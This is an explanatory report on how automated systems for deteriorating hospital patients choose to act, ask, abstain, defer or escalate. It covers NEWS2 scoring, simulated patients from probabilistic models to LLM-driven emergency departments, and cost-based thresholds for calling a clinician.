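# When automated systems should act, abstain or escalate in simulated patient deterioration

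## What does an automated system have to decide when a patient gets worse?

Clinical deterioration is a worsening of a hospital patient's condition, over minutes to days, that may lead to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Hospitals already run software that estimates this risk from a patient's measurements and alerts staff when it is high. Researchers are also building systems that recommend treatments, and others that order tests and page doctors on their own. Each time new information arrives, any of these systems must choose whether to give its answer, ask for more information, decline to answer, leave the decision to a clinician, or summon a clinician at once. A wrong choice can lead to a patient's death, so researchers study these choices with simulated patients.

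### Deterioration on a ward

On a general ward, nurses measure each patient's vital signs, such as breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure, every few hours. According to *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, deterioration on these wards often goes unnoticed for long periods, even though in most cases measurable changes in vital signs could identify the patients at risk. Clinicians call the result "failure to rescue".

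Many hospitals have responded with early warning scores and rapid response teams. An early warning score turns vital signs, and sometimes other data, into a number that estimates the risk of deterioration. A rapid response team comes to the bedside when a patient outside intensive care deteriorates. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, describe it as a round-the-clock service, typically staffed by critical care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists. The medical literature borrows two terms from nerve anatomy to describe this process. The "afferent limb" is recognising the danger and calling for help, and the "efferent limb" is the treatment that follows.

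NEWS2 is the early warning score of the National Health Service in England. The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body for doctors, set out its rules in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Each of six measurements gets 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. The designers set the points partly by clinical opinion. They chose the alarm thresholds by looking at how often each would trigger an alarm and how well it predicted death in hospital. The college excludes children under 16 and pregnant women from its use, because their bodies respond differently to acute illness.

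### An example patient

Consider an adult on a surgical ward, one day after an operation. For an hour the vital signs are normal. Then they change and settle at a blood pressure of 98/60 mmHg (a mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, of about 73), an oxygen saturation of 93% on room air, 24 breaths a minute, a pulse of 105 and a temperature of 37.5 °C. The patient is awake and alert. The college's table gives this score:

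| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | This patient | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 | 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%), usual scale | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 | 93 | 2 |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | – | oxygen | – | air | 0 |
| Systolic (upper) blood pressure, mmHg | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 | 98 | 2 |
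| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 | 105 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused, or not fully awake | alert | 0 |
| Temperature, °C | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | | **7** |

Seven is the lowest score at the emergency level. At that score, the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to immediately inform the patient's medical team, at the level of specialist registrar (a doctor well into specialist training) or above. A team with critical care skills must make an emergency assessment, and staff must monitor the vital signs continuously. A score of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent assessment and observations at least every hour. At 0, the minimum is one set of observations every 12 hours, so a nurse who measured this patient during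 the normal first hour could have followed the chart and not returned for 12 hours. Wards can check more often, but these gaps are one reason to want automated monitoring between checks.

No row scores 3, so an alarm triggered only by a single extreme reading would not sound for this patient. The college points out that a patient can reach a total of 12 without any extreme value. This patient's total is also right on a boundary, since a systolic pressure of 101 instead of 98 would lower it to 6.

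The score also depends on the patient's history. Doctors aim for a lower oxygen saturation (88–92%) in patients who retain carbon dioxide, most often those with chronic lung disease. The college provides a separate scale for use when a blood test has confirmed the retention. On that scale, 93% on room air scores 0, and the same vital signs add up to 5. Software that reads the monitor but has no access to the history cannot determine which total is right.

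The college says a clinician who is more worried than the score warrants must escalate. A clinician who thinks the score is too high must also consult a more senior colleague, who decides whether the patient needs more care.

### Why recognising danger does not ensure a response

When a patient's score is high, someone still has to call for help. Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, cite estimates that staff fail to escalate between 10% and 50% of the time. The width of that range suggests that studies count failures differently. Some of the reasons for not escalating are social. In the earlier studies that Fitzgerald and colleagues reviewed, nurses feared criticism for calling the team without good cause, expected the call to add to their workload, and felt they should contact the patient's own doctor first. For their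 own study, whose title refers to not wanting to cry wolf, Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed six nurses at one Ontario hospital, which is too few to show how common any of these worries is.

Automatic alarms don't depend on one nurse's willingness to call, but somebody still has to answer them. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of more than 100 minutes before staff on surgical wards acknowledged an alert from continuous monitoring. A patient with a score of 5 should have had another full set of observations by then.

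A person or automated system responding to a deterioration alarm has to decide whether the alarm is real and what to do about it. For *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026), physicians reviewed 3,995 American hospital stays in which an early warning score called eCART had crossed its alarm threshold, and found true deterioration in 2,480 of them, about 62%. The rest included false alarms, such as a pulse that jumped because the patient got out of bed. A sizable fraction of the patients who really were deteriorating had not yet received treatment when the score rose, so even after a correct warning, someone still had to decide how to treat them. This doesn't necessarily mean the ward staff had made mistakes, because the reviewers, unlike the ward staff, could read what happened afterwards.

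Staff also notice problems that scores don't capture. Ede and colleagues shadowed staff at two NHS hospital organisations for 105 hours and recorded 151 escalations. Concern about a score prompted 74 of them. Other concerns, most often bleeding, infection or chest pain, prompted the remaining 77. In 66 of the 151 cases, the patient's score was 3 or lower. Most sessions took place on early shifts, and the observer deliberately followed people likely to receive calls, so the roughly even split may not hold on other wards or at night. Still, a system that reads only vital signs would have had little information to act on in many of these cases.

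### Act, ask, abstain, defer, escalate

To *act* is to give an answer, recommendation or treatment without first involving a clinician. For the example patient, a system might recommend intravenous fluid for the low blood pressure. The fluid could be the right treatment if the patient is bleeding internally, but harmful if the heart is failing. A system that outputs "low risk, continue routine observations" has also acted, although nothing visible happens.

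To *ask* is to request a missing piece of information, and whether a question is worth asking depends on what the answer could change. Suppose nobody has recorded the patient's oxygen saturation. The other rows add up to 5 and the missing one can add anything from 0 to 3, so the true total lies between 5 and 8. The answer could turn an urgent assessment into an emergency. Now suppose the temperature is missing instead, and the other rows already add up to 7. No temperature can lower that total, so waiting for a reading only delays the emergency call.

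Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this reasoning on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical calculators (NEWS2 was not among them). A language model read the notes and marked each input as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then computed the lowest and highest possible scores, and the system asked a question only if the answer could change the decision. It reached the correct decision in 99.4% of cases, the same as a system that asked for every missing input, with about half as many questions (0.92 per case against 1.78). Treating missing values as normal lowered accuracy to 91.2% and placed 8.5% of patients at too low a level of urgency. For the example patient, counting the missing saturation as normal gives a total of 5, so the emergency call never goes out. A simulated clinician supplied the answers in the experiment, but on a ward an answer may take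 a while. Since a total of at least 5 already justifies calling someone, a sensible system would ask and escalate at the same time.

To *abstain* is to decline to give an output. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as refusal to provide an answer. To *escalate* is to summon a clinician, or a more senior one, because the patient may need urgent attention. The difference matters a great deal on a ward, though it hardly matters in much of computer science, since a user who gets no answer from a chatbot knows it and can look elsewhere. Suppose a treatment system withholds its recommendation because the example patient is unlike anything in its training data. That may be the right judgement of its own competence, but it doesn't page anyone. If the nurse is busy with someone else, the refusal goes unread and nobody attends to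 the patient, who has a score of 7.

A system should abstain when it doesn't know enough to answer, and escalate when the patient may need a clinician soon. It may escalate without abstaining because it is confident that a patient is in danger, or abstain without escalating because a stable patient's record is too unclear to interpret. For the example patient, it should probably do both by withholding the dose and calling the team.

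To *defer* is to leave a particular decision to a clinician. The term comes from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which studies a model that can either make a prediction or output "PASS" and leave the case to a human decision-maker. The setup assumes that the human always takes up the case. That is reasonable for a judge with a scheduled bail hearing, but a deteriorating patient may not be scheduled to see a doctor. If the system adds "fluids: please review" to a queue that a doctor reads at the end of a shift, it has deferred the decision but has not escalated. *Learning To Help* (2024) criticizes earlier papers on models that can reject a case because they seldom examined what happens after the rejection.

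Published papers use "abstain", "defer" and "escalate" loosely, so the same percentage can mean different things in different papers. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which concerns antibiotic prescribing, treats abstention as a correct and final output in which the system issues no recommendation and records why, for instance because inputs are missing or conflict. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) treats abstention as a possible signal for sending a case to a physician, which is closer to deferral. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between four separate actions: answering, asking, abstaining and escalating. Yet in one analysis they handed the lowest-scoring cases to a human,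 called this deferring, and counted it as escalation.

Clinical writers also use "escalation" loosely. The Royal College of Physicians defines an escalation of care by the urgency of the response and the skills of the responding team, whereas Ede and colleagues include any communication about recognised deterioration or a clinical change. For any reported escalation rate, it helps to know whether a person was told and how soon.

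Researchers score a system's choice against a *reference action*, the correct action at that moment according to the study's authors, clinicians or rules. The college's chart makes escalation the reference action for the example patient. Any other choice is a *missed escalation*, even if the system recommends the right fluid. An *unnecessary escalation* is a call for help when the reference action was something else.

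### Three kinds of system

The number of these actions a system can take depends on its type. The simplest type is a risk model that raises alerts. eCART, for example, uses a patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. In the data used in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, the alert threshold marked the top 5% of risk scores, and 91,131 of 919,319 hospital stays crossed it at least once. A model like this either raises an alert or does not, and unless its designers add a way to flag doubt, staff cannot tell whether the absence of an alert reflects low risk or an uncertain estimate.

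A treatment policy is a rule that maps what is known about a patient to a treatment, such as a dose of fluid or of a drug that raises blood pressure. Much of the research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which doctors repeatedly adjust such doses. The policy has to recommend a dose or withhold one, and its choice at one hour affects the patient's condition at the next. When an alarm goes off, the models in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* predict only which of ten common treatments the patient needs, not the dose.

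The third kind is the language-model agent, a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as reading the chart, ordering a blood test or paging a doctor. It can take all five actions and can also go wrong in more ways. These agents vary widely in design. In the ward agent of Subaharan and colleagues, a fixed calculation from the vital signs determines when to escalate, and the language model only writes the accompanying notes.

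### Why researchers simulate the patients

Nurses have practised on simulated deterioration for years. Kim, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Nurses' Experience Following a Face-to-Face or Web-Based Intervention*, describe a course of three eight-minute scenarios in which the patient gets worse halfway through. A nurse who misses the signs gets feedback, and no patient is harmed. Simulation protects patients in the same way when researchers test software, and this matters more because they may want to run an untested system through thousands of cases and deliberately feed it bad data.

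Simulation also lets researchers replay a case with a different system in charge, or with the same system and one reading deleted. Once a team has treated a real patient, nobody can find out what would have happened if the alarm had stayed silent. Subaharan and colleagues ran each version of their agent on identical patient records, with the same random measurement errors, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the agent.

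They also give rare events as a reason to simulate patients. A researcher studying how a system handles an unusual pattern of decline might wait years for enough real cases, but can write fifty simulated ones in an afternoon and set how fast each patient gets worse. Clinicians can also be simulated. Madras and colleagues found real decisions hard to obtain, so they built simulated decision-makers that were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and tested how a model should hand cases to each.

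## How are deteriorating patients simulated?

A simulated patient can be a page of text, a table of probabilities or a life-sized manikin in a room with staff. For research on escalation, the most important difference is whether the patient responds to what the system does. If researchers fix the patient's course in advance, every system faces the same case and results can be compared directly, but a late call for help doesn't change what happens to the patient. If the patient responds, delay can affect the outcome, but that effect is only as accurate as the simulator's model of physiology.

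| Design | What changes over time | Does the system's action alter the patient? | Who sets the reference action? | What it can show about escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written episodes and vital-sign series | Messages or readings, in a fixed order | No | The author, a panel or a rule | Whether and when a system calls, but not what a delay costs |
| Small probabilistic models | A few coarse vital signs, partly by chance | Yes | Nobody directly; a reward for survival implies it | The cost of bad treatment; calling for help is not an option unless someone adds it |
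| Simulators learned from records | Dozens of measurements | Yes, as predicted from past patients | Outcomes, guidelines or past clinicians | Likely responses to common treatments, mostly in intensive care |
| Training simulators | A conversation or a scripted decline | Sometimes | Teachers | Whether a learner notices the signs that the teacher put in |
| Clinical Environment Simulator | Vital signs, test results, queues for beds and staff | Yes | An answer key for each patient | The cost of delay under the designers' rules |
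| Manikin and staff | Monitor readings and people's behaviour | Yes, if the operator changes the readings | The researchers | How clinicians respond to a system |

To see how much the designs differ, suppose the example patient, with a score of 7, is in each one and the system waits another half hour.

### Cases written in advance

In the simplest design, researchers write down everything that will happen. Zheng and colleagues wrote short episodes in matched versions that differ in one respect, such as a deleted fact. Subaharan and colleagues needed hours of vital signs, so they had a language model, DeepSeek, write hourly readings for surgical patients. These were too smooth, so the researchers added sudden spikes, brief recoveries and stray readings to prevent an agent from succeeding just by following a steady trend. They then computed the window of hours in which an escalation would count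 as on time. They don't claim that their data are as realistic as a physiological simulator's.

When a patient's readings are a fixed series written in advance, the system's decisions can't change them. If the system waits half an hour, it may be marked down for lateness, but the delay doesn't make the patient any worse. If it correctly escalates at hour three, the readings for hour four still describe a patient nobody has come to see. A fixed series can therefore be used to assess the first escalation, but little after it.

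Nothing that happens to the patient can prove an answer right or wrong, so the results depend heavily on who wrote the reference answers. The protocol for the episodes in *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Zheng et al., 2026) calls for two qualified annotators to choose the reference action independently and a third to settle disagreements. Zheng and colleagues used one author's labels instead. A "missed escalation" in their results therefore means that the model departed from one person's policy, which may differ from what a group of clinicians would have chosen.

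Some newer environments let an agent question a simulated patient but score its decisions against fixed data. In *ClinEnv* (2026), an agent plays the attending physician for a real hospital stay and must question a simulated patient, nurse, laboratory and history-keeper before each decision. This tests whether the agent asks for the right information. But its decisions are scored against the patient's recorded course, so it can lose marks for a reasonable choice that the real doctors didn't make. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trains agents to talk with a simulated patient and then submit a diagnosis, an urgency level and a plan. Its simulator does not model how treatment affects the body. Instead, an automatic grader compares the plan with the scenario data.

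### A sepsis patient made of probabilities

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) builds a very simple simulation of patients who respond to treatment, each with four vital signs. Heart rate and blood pressure can each be low, normal or high, oxygen can be low or normal, and glucose has five levels from very low to very high. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose less stable.

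At every step, the policy turns antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) on or off independently, which gives eight possible actions. The patient dies if at least three of the four vital signs are abnormal at once, and is discharged when all four are normal and no treatment is active. The policy receives +1 for discharge, −1 for death and 0 if neither has happened after 20 steps.

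Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used an adapted version and printed every probability in it. The treatments work as follows:

| Treatment | Effect while on | Effect of stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotics | High heart rate becomes normal (50%); high blood pressure becomes normal (50%) | Normal heart rate becomes high (10%); normal blood pressure becomes high (50%) |
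| Ventilation | Low oxygen becomes normal (70%) | Normal oxygen becomes low (10%) |
| Vasopressors, no diabetes | Low blood pressure becomes normal (70%); normal becomes high (70%) | Normal blood pressure becomes low (10%); high becomes normal (10%) |
| Vasopressors, diabetes | Low blood pressure becomes normal (50%) or high (40%); normal becomes high (90%); glucose rises one level (50%) | Normal blood pressure becomes low (5%); high becomes normal (5%) |

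A vital sign that no treatment has affected moves up or down a level with a probability of 10%, or 30% for glucose in a patient with diabetes. The combinations of vital signs, active treatments and diabetes status give 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 8 × 2 = 1,440 possible patient states.

A patient without diabetes whose blood pressure and oxygen are both low would die if one more sign became abnormal. With vasopressors and ventilation, the chance that both signs are normal at the next step is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If the treatments continue after that, the vasopressors will probably push the blood pressure too high, and the patient can't go home until both treatments stop. Stopping them carries a 10% risk that the blood pressure falls again and a 10% risk that the oxygen does.

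The simulator is very different from real sepsis, and Tang and Wiens call it "crudely modeled". Low blood pressure is a major danger in real sepsis, but the simulator's antibiotics affect only high blood pressure. The model also doesn't represent the infection. An untreated patient's signs fluctuate with no tendency to get worse, so waiting half an hour is dangerous only if the patient is already near the three-sign limit. That limit is also crude. If "normal" means the range that scores 0 on NEWS2, the example patient has an abnormal pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, and the simulator would count the patient as dead even though they are awake and alert.

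Because the simulator's true probabilities are known, a computer can calculate which action leads to the highest average reward, so nobody has to label the right one. It can also calculate how good any policy is, and Oberst and Sontag used this to show how an evaluation based on records can go wrong. They generated 1,000 patients under a good policy with access to all the patient information, then hid glucose and diabetes and learned a new policy from the remaining data. One standard estimate of the new policy's average reward was 0.81, against 0.31 for the original. When they ran the new policy on new simulated patients, its true average was −0.27, which means more patients died than went home.

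The new policy had stopped treating patients whose glucose was dangerously low. In the data without glucose, patients whose other three signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped, so stopping appeared beneficial. The hidden glucose explains only part of the problem, since a policy learned from all the variables still averaged −0.19, perhaps because 1,000 patients are too few to learn how 1,440 states behave. With real records, the researchers would have had only the overly favorable estimate.

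For the same reason, Tang and Wiens used the simulator to test the estimation methods. They trained 96 policies, calculated the true value of each, and checked which method ranked them best from records alone. The best method's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) also ran most of their tests in environments where the outcome of every strategy is known.

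Replaying a single case with a different treatment is difficult when chance affects the outcome. Suppose half of the patients in some state recover without a drug and 60% recover with it, and one particular patient recovered without it. If the drug never prevents a recovery, this patient would certainly have recovered with it too. If the outcome with the drug is independent of the outcome without it, the chance is 60%. Both mechanisms produce the same recovery rates, so even unlimited data on those rates would not distinguish them.

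Oberst and Sontag resolve this by assuming that each possible next state has a random number *g* attached, and that the patient moves to the state with the largest log *p* + *g*, where *p* is that state's probability. To replay the case, they draw random numbers consistent with what really happened, keep them, and change only the probabilities. The outcome can then change only to a state whose probability has risen relative to the observed state's. Under this rule, the patient above would have recovered with the drug too. The assumption doesn't affect average results over many patients, but it does affect any claim that a particular simulated patient would have lived with an earlier call.

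None of the simulator's eight actions involves calling anyone, so researchers who want to study deferral or escalation have to add a clinician and decide how good that clinician is and how soon they arrive.

### Simulators built from hospital records

An obvious improvement is to take the probabilities from real patients. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) did this in *ICU-Sepsis*, using the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from American intensive care. They cut each stay into four-hour blocks and grouped similar patient conditions with a clustering algorithm, which gave 716 states in all. The 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressor. They estimated the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action by counting how often it had happened in the records.

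In this simulator, 78% of patients survive when a policy picks doses at random and 88% survive under the best possible policy, so policies that do better than random can differ by at most ten percentage points. One reason for the narrow range is that the simulator replaces rare actions. If doctors gave a certain dose in a certain state fewer than about 20 times, the data are too thin to estimate its effect, so the simulator substitutes a random choice among the more common doses. This substitution is sensible for a benchmark of learning algorithms but awkward for research on abstention, because a system ought to hold back from giving an unusual dose to an unusual patient, and in this simulator even an extreme overdose does no more harm than an average treatment. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice.

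Four-hour blocks are also too coarse for the example patient. The simulator can't represent a half-hour wait at all.

Chang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) aimed for much more detail in *Organ-Agents*. They trained a separate language model for each of nine body systems, such as the heart and circulation or the kidneys, on records of 7,134 sepsis patients and 7,895 patients without sepsis. A further model selects which other systems to include when predicting each one, and another corrects errors that would otherwise build up over time. Together, the models predict the course of 125 measurements and other clinical variables.

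The researchers tested the simulation on 4,509 patients held back from training. The average squared error was below 0.16 for every body system, though it is hard to translate that figure into clinical terms. Errors grew over the 12 hours simulated. On patients from two hospitals in Tianjin, errors for the heart, lungs and nervous system were typically 20–30% higher. Fifteen critical care doctors rated the simulated courses 3.9 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for how well the measurements fitted together.

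The most important check for escalation is whether the simulator reproduces chains of events, such as a fall in blood pressure followed by signs of kidney failure. It reproduced between 79% and 86% of the events in the right order, depending on the chain, with average timing errors of up to 1.9 hours. That may be accurate enough for studying how organ failure spreads, but it is poor for studying when to call for help, since a ward patient with a score of 5 needs new observations within an hour. Chang and colleagues chose test patients whose real course had already followed much of the chain, so this test can't measure how often the simulator produces a decline in patients who in fact stayed stable.

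They then simulated different fluid strategies and found severity scores close to those of similar real patients who had received such treatment. This comparison is more relevant than accuracy on the treatment each patient got, because a simulator for testing decisions must be right about treatments the patient did not get. The comparison still assumes that the matched patients are similar in ways the records don't capture. Doctors give more treatment to patients who look sicker, so a model trained on records can easily attribute the effects of illness to the treatment.

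A learned patient model can also be part of the system that makes the decision. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SepsisAgent, a language-model agent that consults a simulated patient before it prescribes. The agent proposes several doses of fluid and vasopressor, gets a prediction of how the patient would respond to each, and then revises its choice. Wu and colleagues trained the patient model on 20,092 intensive care stays, again in four-hour steps. Given one patient who later had the bad outcome and one who did not, the model ranks their risk correctly about 80% of the time.

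Giving a language model access to these predictions did not reliably help. Wu and colleagues tried it with three general-purpose models. On one standard measure, the estimated value of the treatments rose for two of them but fell from 8.17 to 4.05 for the third, Gemini-3-Flash. The rate of overdosing rose for all three, though only marginally for Gemini-3-Flash. The models tended to choose whatever improved the next predicted readings, even when it was worse in the long run. The researchers then trained an agent to use the predictions, and it beat the other methods they tested.

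These values are estimates from old records, and the same kind of estimate was misleading in Oberst and Sontag's experiment. GPT-4.1-mini, without any simulator, got a higher estimated value than the hospital's clinicians (6.13 against 5.06), even though it followed sepsis guidelines less often (81% of the time against 95%). It might have been better than the clinicians, but it seems more likely that the estimate is unreliable.

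All three of these simulators were trained on records from intensive care, where escalation on a ward often leads. A study of missed escalation needs data on what happens to patients on a general ward when nobody responds, and these records contain little of it.

### Simulators made for students

Medical schools also use simulated patients, but many of these are meant to teach conversation. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) describes human actors who portray a condition and computer programs that students can question at any hour. Its test of quality is whether human raters can tell generated answers from a real patient's, so a virtual patient could pass without simulating blood pressure.

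Emergency training includes deterioration, though often as a scripted event. *Playable Pressure* (2026) examines the design of a virtual-reality game for emergency responders, in which a pool of blood appears under one casualty and another loses signs of life. The design documents specify these visual changes in more detail than the clinical ones, and death comes suddenly, without a series of warning signs that a player could act on. That can suit a lesson about working under pressure, but an automated system tested on such a casualty would have nothing to detect in the half hour before death, so the test couldn't distinguish an early escalation from a lucky guess.

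Even when a simulated patient declines gradually, a teacher has usually written the case to teach a lesson. The case includes detectable signs, and the reference action is whatever the course teaches. On a real ward, most of the patients a system monitors are not about to get worse.

### The Clinical Environment Simulator

Luo, Kim and colleagues proposed simulating the hospital as well as the patient in *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (*Nature Medicine*, March 2026). The abstract describes the design mostly in the conditional. A "patient engine" would simulate the disease and the response to treatment, and a "hospital engine" would track beds, staff and equipment, so one patient's scan could delay another's. The proposal also included simultaneous emergencies, system failures and scores for hospital efficiency. In June, a trade news item from HLTH, *SNUH and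 Harvard Launch First Virtual Hospital for Medical AI Validation* (2026), reported that the whole platform had been developed.

*Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of a working version and tests an agent in it. The agent is the only physician in an emergency department for a six-hour shift, divided into 72 turns of five minutes. Twelve patients arrive over the shift, and the department has four beds, six nurses and one CT scanner. A full examination takes the physician 10 minutes, a basic blood test takes 30 minutes, and a specialist responds 10 to 20 minutes after a request. This version scores the care of each patient, but the paper describes no efficiency score or system failures.

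Each patient is based on a real, de-identified emergency visit and belongs to one of three classes. The mildest cases never deteriorate. Moderate cases have a hidden deadline between 90 and 120 minutes, and severe cases have one between 30 and 60. Vital signs stay close to their starting values until the deadline. If the agent hasn't completed a list of required actions by then, the vital signs worsen in three stages, and they recover once the agent completes the list. A severe patient can go into cardiac arrest, which takes up 20 to 30 minutes of the physician's time while the other patients wait. The language model GPT-4.1 writes the vital signs, examination findings and test results.

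So the example patient, a moderate case, would be no worse off if the agent waited from minute 40 to minute 70, but might start to decline if it waited from minute 80 to minute 110. Real patients don't have a fixed deadline. The simulator can test whether an agent keeps track of twelve patients and gets to the urgent ones in time, which no fixed episode can. But the designers chose how much harm each delay does, so the simulator can't be used to measure that harm.

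The way the simulator scores escalation also fits this subject poorly. GPT-4.1, in a second role, compares the agent's actions with an answer key and gives marks from 1 to 5 for diagnosis, required actions, timeliness and where the patient goes next. An agent that correctly diagnoses a deteriorating patient and calls the rapid response team may get only 2 for timeliness. That mark makes sense for a physician who should have treated the patient earlier, but ward-monitoring software can't treat anyone, and the same call could be its reference action. A poor score in this simulator is therefore not evidence that a system would fail to call for help on a ward.

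Yuan and colleagues cite two checks by Luo and colleagues. In the first, a physician agreed with an automatic plausibility checker on 92.5% of 2,802 items from the simulator. In the second, a human rater's scores for 48 cases agreed closely with the automatic judge's. These checks support the grading and the surface plausibility of the patients, but they don't test whether real patients would have responded to the same treatment in the same way. Because one model family both generates the patients and grades the care, Yuan and colleagues had four other models regrade their main comparison, and the improvement appeared in all four sets of grades. They still describe success in the simulator as a proxy for clinical competence, not as evidence of it.

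### Manikins and staff

Physical simulation, unlike the designs so far, includes real clinicians who might ignore the system. Staff work in a mock-up of a hospital room with a manikin, and an operator controls what appears on the monitor. If the example patient's team waits half an hour, the operator can lower the blood pressure, following a script or their own judgement. The physiology is therefore no more realistic than the script or the operator's judgement, but the staff's behaviour is real, including whether they notice an alert, whether they believe it and how long they take to act.

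Manikin studies take a lot of clinicians' time. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers at Imperial College London recruited 38 intensive care physicians for sessions of about an hour each. An agent in the Clinical Environment Simulator can work through a shift of twelve patients in under two hours with nobody present, and a fixed set of written episodes takes even less time. A manikin study can include only a few scenarios, so it is badly suited to finding rare failures, but it can show whether staff come when the system escalates.

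## When is handing over better than acting?

Escalating every patient would catch every deterioration but overwhelm the clinicians who have to respond. A useful rule has to balance the harm of a missed escalation against the burden of an unnecessary one. When the system makes many decisions about the same patient, the rule also has to account for the effects of escalating later instead of now.

### A threshold for a single decision

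Suppose a system must choose once between escalating and not escalating, and *p* is the probability that the patient really needs a clinician. Each of the four possible results has a value:

| | Patient needs a clinician | Patient does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System escalates | gain u_TP (true positive) | cost c_FP (false positive) |
| System does not escalate | cost c_FN (false negative) | gain u_TN (true negative) |

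The expected utility of a choice is the average value of its results, weighted by their probabilities. For escalating it is p × u_TP − (1 − p) × c_FP, and for not escalating it is (1 − p) × u_TN − p × c_FN. Escalating is at least as good when

p × (u_TP + c_FN) ≥ (1 − p) × (u_TN + c_FP),

which rearranges to

p ≥ (u_TN + c_FP) / (u_TP + c_FN + u_TN + c_FP).

The numerator is the total loss from calling for a patient who is fine, which is the penalty for the call plus the missed gain from not calling. The denominator is that loss plus the total loss from not calling for a patient who is not fine.

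Now give both correct choices a reward of 1 and an unnecessary call a cost of 1. The threshold becomes 2 / (3 + c_FN), and it falls as missed escalations get more costly:

| Cost of a missed escalation | Escalate when *p* is at least | Unnecessary calls per needed call, at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 2/13 ≈ 0.15 | 5.5 |

For a patient with a 20% chance of needing help, escalating has an expected utility of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in every row. If the penalty for a miss is 5, not escalating has an expected utility of 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the system should not escalate. If the penalty is 10, that utility falls to 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2, so the system should escalate.

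Zheng and colleagues fixed a cost ratio of 5:1 in advance for their benchmark of language models. With these rewards, one needed call is worth three unnecessary ones, because the system also gains from correctly leaving a patient alone. Without any rewards, the threshold would be 1/6 and one needed call would be worth five unnecessary ones. So a published cost ratio doesn't determine the rule unless the rewards are also given.

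Many alarms are not close to any of these thresholds. About 62% of the eCART alarms that physicians reviewed were genuine, and that probability justifies a call in all three rows. The choice of costs matters for patients whose probability is between roughly 15% and 50%. For them, the rule also depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, which is difficult to get.

### Who should set the costs?

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, leave this job to experts in the field who understand the risks. They would set a lower penalty for calling a clinician in critical care than in the care of a chronic illness, so that the system calls more readily. That seems right but incomplete, because clinicians have a stake in the choice. They do the extra work when a call is unnecessary, but the patient suffers when a needed call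 is never made, so a threshold chosen only by clinicians could easily end up too high.

It is also hard to give a missed escalation a numerical weight, such as 10. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, avoid fixing the weights in advance by computing a set of policies, each best for some weighting of two goals. The user then compares the results and picks one. A hospital could similarly decide how many unnecessary calls it would accept for each needed one, then set the escalation threshold from that ratio.

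When staff are few, an unnecessary call does more harm because the responder may have to leave another patient who is in danger. If the weight given to that harm rises from 1 to 4 while the weight for a miss stays at 5, the threshold for calling rises from 0.25 to 5/11, or about 0.45. A patient with a 30% chance of needing help would then prompt a call on a well-staffed day but not on a short-staffed night. This adjustment is arithmetically correct, but it can hide a staffing problem from the people who could fix it. A fixed trigger, such as a NEWS2 score of 7, at least leaves a record of calls that nobody had time to answer.

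The formula also handles one patient at a time, so it can't determine where to send two free responders when five patients are above the threshold. They should go where their arrival makes the most difference, which isn't always to the patient with the highest *p*. A patient who is very likely to deteriorate but already has a doctor at the bedside gains little from another call.

### Learning where the clinician does better

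So far, this report has counted a clinician's arrival as a benefit whenever the patient needs one. Who should make a particular decision, such as a diagnosis or a dose, depends on whether the system or the clinician is more likely to get it right. "Learning to defer" means training a model to judge this from past cases.

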